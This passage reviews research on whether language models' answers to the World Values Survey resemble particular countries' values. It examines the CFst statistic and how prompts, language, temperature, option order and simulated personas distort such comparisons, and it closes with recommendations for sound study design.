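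One possible cause is that models exaggerate what they associate with a nationality. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, for example, Gemini answered as a Dutch person and described its ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama, answering as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade". Luther and Brown found a similar pattern in their scores, where GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 changed their answers more between countries than the other models did and appeared to overshoot.

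In that study, cultural prompting reduced the total distance from the six countries for seven of the eight models, by 17 percent for GPT-5, but increased it by 27 percent for Llama 3.1. It also failed for France, where every model told to answer as a French person was closer to the United States than to France. The uncertain constants affect these figures too, though Tao and colleagues' results independently support the conclusion that cultural prompting reduces the distance on average but can increase it for particular countries.

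Qi and colleagues found that naming the country in the prompt improved the match only slightly, and a country's wealth still predicted how well GPT-3.5 matched it. Their finding that the model represented East Asia and Russia fairly well comes from these prompts. It shows that GPT-3.5 could imitate people from those places reasonably well when told the country, not that it answered like them by default.

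Asking in the local language might seem a more natural way to obtain local values. *LLMs and Cultural Values* tested this by combining languages with instructions about whose perspective to take. For each question, the study measured whether models' answers rose and fell across the 11 countries in the same way as people's answers. The average correlations were:

| Prompt | Hofstede's dimensions | WVS questions |
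|---|---|---|
| Local language, answer as a human | .10 | .23 |
| Local language, answer as a person of that nationality | .28 | .38 |
| English, answer as a person of that nationality | .53 | .44 |

Naming the nationality helped more than changing the language, and it worked best in English. But the models did not reproduce the overall pattern of a country's answers. When they answered in Arabic as a human, their average correlation across the WVS questions was .26 with Egypt and .69 with both Germany and the United States. When they answered in English as an Indian person, the correlation was .20 with India and .67 with Germany.

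Across the prompts, the models leaned toward the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The comparison covered only 11 countries, none of them Nordic. People in those four countries answer these questions in much the same way, so a model that resembles Germans will also resemble the Japanese to some extent.

Vicario and colleagues covered far more countries, asking GPT-4o mini each question in the languages interviewers had used in each country. The answers varied between languages but still best matched those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. The differences between WEIRD and other countries were often smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys, while the differences within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

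Language can still have a larger effect than the choice of model. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 WVS questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. This is compatible with the weak results for local languages, because changing the language can change a model's answers a lot without bringing them closer to those of the people who speak it.

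### The model and its training

Most of the detailed country comparisons use models released by 2025. In July 2026, The Economist gave 25 frontier models the World Values Survey and placed them on the kind of map Tao and colleagues used. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), most of the models were in the self-expression half and far from most countries. The five earlier GPT versions were in the same half, so the lean toward self-expression has lasted through several generations of models and appears in many companies' products.

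But the models were also far from one another, and they did not group by company. Tunguz notes that a Gemini model and a Qwen model were neighbors, as were GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, while DeepSeek R1 was far from the later DeepSeek V4 Flash. A result for one model may not hold for its successor.

The label "American" is also doubtful for recent models. *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026) describes a study by the Toronto company Transformer Lab, which found that leading models often reflect Canadian public opinion more closely than American opinion on social and political questions. The two countries are so close on the American scale that a modest change in the questions could reverse their order. The distinction matters for any claim that US companies are exporting American values, but matters little for the claim that models are WEIRD.

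Chinese models offer a rough test of whether a developer's country shapes the answers. Luther and Brown found that both DeepSeek models were further from China than from any other country they tested. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found much the same pattern of answers in models from the United States, Europe and China. Developers in different countries may train their models on similar text, and may also use similar methods to adjust them after the initial training.

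Results from BLOOM, a model trained on text in 46 languages, are more direct evidence about the training-data explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that similarity to a country depended less on how WEIRD the country was for BLOOM than for GPT-3.5 (slopes of −0.66 and −0.91, where 0 would mean no relationship). More varied text may have reduced the bias, but did not remove it. BLOOM also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and a model that gives more random answers would have a flatter slope whatever its training text.

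Tao and colleagues suggest that training with human feedback may have contributed to a shift toward secular values between GPT versions. On the Inglehart-Welzel map, GPT-3 was near the world average between traditional and secular values. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, was much more secular, and the average distance between the model and a country rose from 2.39 to 3.35. The feedback cannot easily account for the lean toward self-expression, because GPT-3 already had it. OpenAI may also have changed the training text between the two versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback.

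Qi and colleagues tested whether three measures of internet use could explain the bias. The number of internet users in a country, which comes closest to the amount of text its people could contribute, did not correlate with how well GPT-3.5 matched that country. The percentage of people online did not explain the bias either. Only internet freedom, a rating of access, censorship and users' rights, explained part of it. They estimated that it accounted for roughly a third of the effect of being Western and a quarter of the effect of wealth.

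This is weak support for "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". Internet freedom may affect what people are willing to write, but it doesn't measure how much of their writing enters a model's training data. Freedom House produces both the internet freedom ratings and the democracy scores in the study, so internet freedom may partly stand in for democracy. GPT-3.5 also imitated the East Asian countries and Russia fairly well, although their internet access was not especially free.

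## Checking whether a model's answers can count as a population

Muthukrishna and colleagues designed CFst for groups of people. WVS respondents are distinct individuals who are sampled to represent their country and have learned many of their values from other people there.

Repeated sampling meets none of these conditions. A thousand answers from GPT come from one system responding to one prompt, and no answer has influenced any other. If a researcher asks each question in a separate conversation, nothing links an answer about religion to an answer about divorce, whereas a survey gets both from the same person. CFst can still be calculated without those links because it treats questions one at a time. A method like Liew and colleagues' classifier, which identifies a person's country from their whole set of answers, wouldn't work because there would be no individuals to classify.

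### Worked examples with one question

Suppose that 70 percent of a country's respondents answer yes to a question and that a model always answers yes. With samples of equal size, the formula in AnthroTools gives a CFst of 0.176. A second model that answers yes 40 percent of the time gets 0.091. The second model looks about twice as close to the country, even though it usually gives the minority answer.

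Both models' yes shares differ from the country's by 30 points, so they are equally far from it whether we compare averages or use the Wasserstein distance, which is 0.30 for each. CFst gives them different distances because it divides by the total variance, which is smaller when the model never says no. It therefore counts a lack of disagreement as a cultural difference. That is reasonable for a country whose people are unanimous, but a model's answers may be uniform for reasons unrelated to culture.

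If a model always answers yes and the samples are the same size, CFst simplifies to (1 − p)/(1 + p), where p is the country's yes share. A country where 95 percent say yes is 0.026 from the model, and an evenly divided country is 0.333 from it. If the model answers yes half the time, the order reverses, with the first country at 0.25 and the second at zero. How much a model's answers vary can therefore affect which countries look closest to it.

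The number of answers also matters, because AnthroTools weights each group by its size. This table shows CFst between 1,000 people, 70 percent of whom say yes, and different numbers of model answers:

| Model answers | Model always says yes | Model says yes 40 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.176 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 0.280 | 0.030 |

A country's sample size reflects a survey's budget and design, whereas the researcher chooses how many answers to collect from a model. Here, that choice moves one model away from the country and the other toward it. Giving both groups a weight of one half, whatever their size, removes the problem.

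Temperature has a similar effect. A model that matches the country exactly at a temperature of 1, with a 70 percent probability of yes, would say yes 77 percent of the time at 0.7 and always at 0. Its CFst from the country would rise from 0 to 0.006 and then to 0.176, with no change to the model. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) lists published studies that used temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1. The language a model reasons in can matter too. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning in languages other than English made models' English answers more varied.

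A bootstrap interval captures none of this, because it covers only the change to expect from another 1,000 draws under the same prompt. For the model that always says yes, every resample of its answers is also all yes. With 1,000 people and 1,000 model answers, the interval around the CFst of 0.176 runs from about 0.16 to 0.20, and all of that uncertainty comes from the human sample. If reversing the order of the options then made the model always say no, CFst would be 0.54. Collecting more draws would narrow the interval but give the researcher no information about other prompts or models.

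### Constant answers and unstable ones

Such reversals do happen. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), Park, Schoenegger and Zhu ran 14 of the Many Labs 2 studies on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each, at a temperature of 1. They could not analyze six of the studies as planned because nearly all the runs gave the same answer to a key question. In every run, the model chose a kiss from a favorite movie star over $50, as did 51 percent of the human participants. In every run, it also answered that pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people is wrong, as did 83 percent of the participants. With the model and the participants weighted equally, CFst is 0.32 for the kiss and 0.09 for the trolley, and the difference comes entirely from how divided the participants were.

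The answers still lacked variety when Park and colleagues described a person with a random combination of demographic traits in each prompt. All 982 runs still rejected pushing the man. Reversing the order of the answer options left six of nine constant answers largely unchanged but changed the other three, including the model's political identity. In the original order, 99.6 percent of the runs identified as strongly conservative, and in the reverse order 99.3 percent identified as strongly liberal, because the model nearly always picked the last option. CFst between these two sets of answers is 0.98, almost the maximum, although both sets came from the same model.

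Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found a different problem when they read answer probabilities directly. They gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. All the models tended to favor whichever answer was labeled "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, base models, trained only to predict text, gave the options almost equal probabilities on every question. The answers of models with further training varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4's were closer to the Census Bureau's data than to equal probabilities on only 6 of the 25 questions.

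Choosing by position could produce both patterns, since a model that always chooses the last option gives constant answers when the order is fixed and evenly spread answers when it varies. But it cannot explain the answers that stayed constant when Park and colleagues reversed the order.

This even spread can make a model look similar to any country whose opinions are evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues extended their analysis to some 2,300 questions from the WVS and a Pew Research Center survey, covering about 60 national populations. Models again appeared to match best the populations whose answers were most evenly divided. The study used other distance measures, but the example of the model that says yes half the time shows that CFst has the same tendency. Researchers should therefore check whether a country merely has evenly divided opinions before concluding that a model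 shares its values.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested newer models than those two studies did, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions with answers from 15 countries. It reversed the scale or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These trivial changes of format often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries, a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

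Khan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. When it had to choose a side, it appeared to rank the countries, as an earlier study had reported. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option for every pair. Adding one answer category, which is one extra allele in CFst, changed the answers from varied to constant.

When Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from particular countries, the average distance between models and people was 6.1 times the distance between the countries. A prompt optimized on half of the questions reduced this to 1.9 times. Part of this gap may be an artifact, because the models ran at a temperature of 0. If each country's figure was an average, it could fall between two options, while the model had to pick one.

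*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) found that models' answers varied little on any one question and that the direction of the bias changed from topic to topic. The changing direction is a more serious challenge to the population analogy than the low variance, because it suggests that no single group gives that mixture of answers. Unstable answers might still belong to a recognizable group if they shifted together.

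### Simulated populations

A researcher can have the model produce a varied group instead of asking it one question many times. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models to imagine surveying random people about a topic and to write down their replies. They collected 300 responses from each model in each of four languages: Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. A second model labeled each imagined reply as for or against, giving a share in favor that CFst could use.

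Rystrøm and colleagues then checked whether repeated simulations produced the same pattern of opinions. For resampled human data, the correlation between repetitions was 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. The models were less consistent, especially outside English. A model's consistency also predicted how well it matched human opinion better than its language skills did. Some of that relationship is mathematical, since answers that barely correlate between repetitions cannot correlate strongly with anything else.

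Detailed personas (descriptions of imaginary people) can supply much more variation. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, generated 93,312 of them, one for every combination of ten cultural variables. When a model answered as these personas, its positions on the Inglehart-Welzel map covered a much wider area than the averages of real countries do, as one would expect of individuals. But the researchers supplied much of this variation by specifying the personas' happiness, trust and national pride, all of which the map's questions cover. Rare combinations of traits also counted as much as common ones, so the personas do not represent the population of any country.

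A simulation also has to reproduce the differences between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested this with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Participants had rated 150 scenarios, each combining an everyday behavior, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, with a situation. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

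The models' estimates varied between societies only 43 to 49 percent as much as the survey's averages did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a behavior, with average correlations between .23 and .33. Within a society, they spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so a general tendency to avoid extreme numbers does not explain the low variation between societies. Changing the question or the response scale did not remove this shortfall for any of the four models. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) had earlier found much the same on Hofstede's dimensions, with all countries close together and near the middle.

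CFst squares the differences between groups, so halving a difference affects it more than it affects an average. If 70 percent of people in one country and 50 percent in another say yes, CFst is 0.042. If a simulation gives 65 and 55 percent instead, CFst falls to 0.010, a quarter of the original value.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest. When the researchers compared the same ratings with survey data, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest out of 90 societies, so a model's estimates for the United States are a poor substitute for a sample of Americans.

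Training a model on survey answers can bring its answers closer to people's while reducing the differences between countries. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small open models on WVS answers from 14 countries, then asked them to answer as people with specified nationalities and demographic traits. After training, each model's answers matched those of the corresponding people better, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But a score for how much the answers differed between personas from different countries fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 for every model, compared with 37.9 for the human respondents. The fine-tuned models chose the most common human answer more often than people did, and on average they used little more than one option per question, compared with 3.6 for people.

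Zhang and colleagues compared each persona's answer with one person's answer, which helps explain this result. If 70 percent of people say yes and the personas' traits don't help predict which people do, a model that always says yes is right 70 percent of the time. A model that says yes for a random 70 percent of the personas reproduces the population exactly but is right only 58 percent of the time. Scoring individual matches therefore favors the model that shows no disagreement. CFst would favor the second model, which has a distance of 0 from the population, compared with 0.176 for the first.

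But if a simulation gives every member of a country the majority's answer, the CFst distances between simulated countries become almost meaningless. Two countries where 55 and 45 percent of people answer yes are only 0.01 apart in reality, but 1 apart in the simulation because their majorities differ. If the shares are 95 and 55 percent, both countries have a yes majority, so the simulated distance is 0 even though the real one is 0.21.

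### Defenses of the population analogy

One reply to these objections is that CFst need only describe a difference between two sets of answers. Muthukrishna and colleagues already accept survey answers as phenotypes, or outward traits, without requiring proof that every answer came from social learning. On this view, a model's answers are phenotypes too. The calculation is then legitimate, and 0.176 correctly describes the difference between the two response distributions. It does not show that the model has a culture, or that the difference means the same as an equally large one between two countries.

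Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, offer a more ambitious defense. They point out that geneticists treat a population as a probability distribution from which individuals draw their alleles. A language model is also a probability distribution, so they treat each model as a population, each prompt as a gene, and each possible continuation as an allele. They sampled 32 continuations of each of 128 prompts and compared models using Nei's genetic distance, an alternative to FST. The method correctly reconstructed the family tree of five related models and largely grouped 156 models by family.

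This is good evidence that genetic methods can detect kinship between models, but weaker support for using them to compare a model with a country, because Yax and colleagues compared models only with one another and could check the results against known ancestry. They did not test the effect of temperature, and the hidden text that chat services add to prompts complicated their comparisons.

Two standard measures from population genetics also disagree about the earlier example. Nei's distance is the negative logarithm of a similarity score, which is 1 when two populations have identical allele frequencies. On this measure, the model that always says yes is 0.08 from the country, and the model that says yes 40 percent of the time is 0.18 from it. On CFst, the second model is closer. The analogy with a population therefore does not settle which model is closer to the country.

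Other replies to this objection change what counts as the sample. Reading the answer probabilities directly removes the noise of repeated draws, but the results still depend on the prompt. Varying the prompts addresses that dependence, provided the analysis treats each prompt as one case. Suppose a researcher collects 50 answers to each of 20 wordings of a question, and the model always answers yes to 12 wordings and no to the other 8. The yes share is 60 percent. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a confidence interval of about 57 to 63 percent, while resampling the wordings gives one of roughly 40 to 80 percent.

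A sample of many models comes closest to the original idea of CFst. Models are distinct systems, and developers often build new ones from existing ones or train them on overlapping text, which is loosely comparable to cultural inheritance. But given the family groupings in *PhyloLM*, 20 models from three families are not 20 independent cases. Such a sample represents the models a researcher chose to include, and the result would reveal little about any one of them.

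### What a sound study would report

A researcher using CFst with a model should first state whether the sample represents draws from one prompt, a set of prompts, simulated people, or several models. The researcher should also report the exact model version, the temperature, the full prompts, the share of unusable replies, and the response distribution for each question. The distributions are needed because readers cannot tell from an average CFst whether a distance comes from different opinions or from a lack of variation.

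The calculation should give the model and the country equal weight. The study should report the difference in averages and the Wasserstein distance beside CFst, so that readers can see whether the measures rank countries differently. The researcher should randomize the order of the options and resample prompts as well as answers when calculating intervals. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design in advance, which would prevent a researcher from trying many formats and publishing the one with the most striking result. They also suggest that researchers try to break their own findings.

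An artificial respondent that chooses among the options at random would be a useful baseline, alongside one that gives typical worldwide answers. If either is as close to a country as the model is, the model's closeness to that country is not evidence that it shares the country's values.
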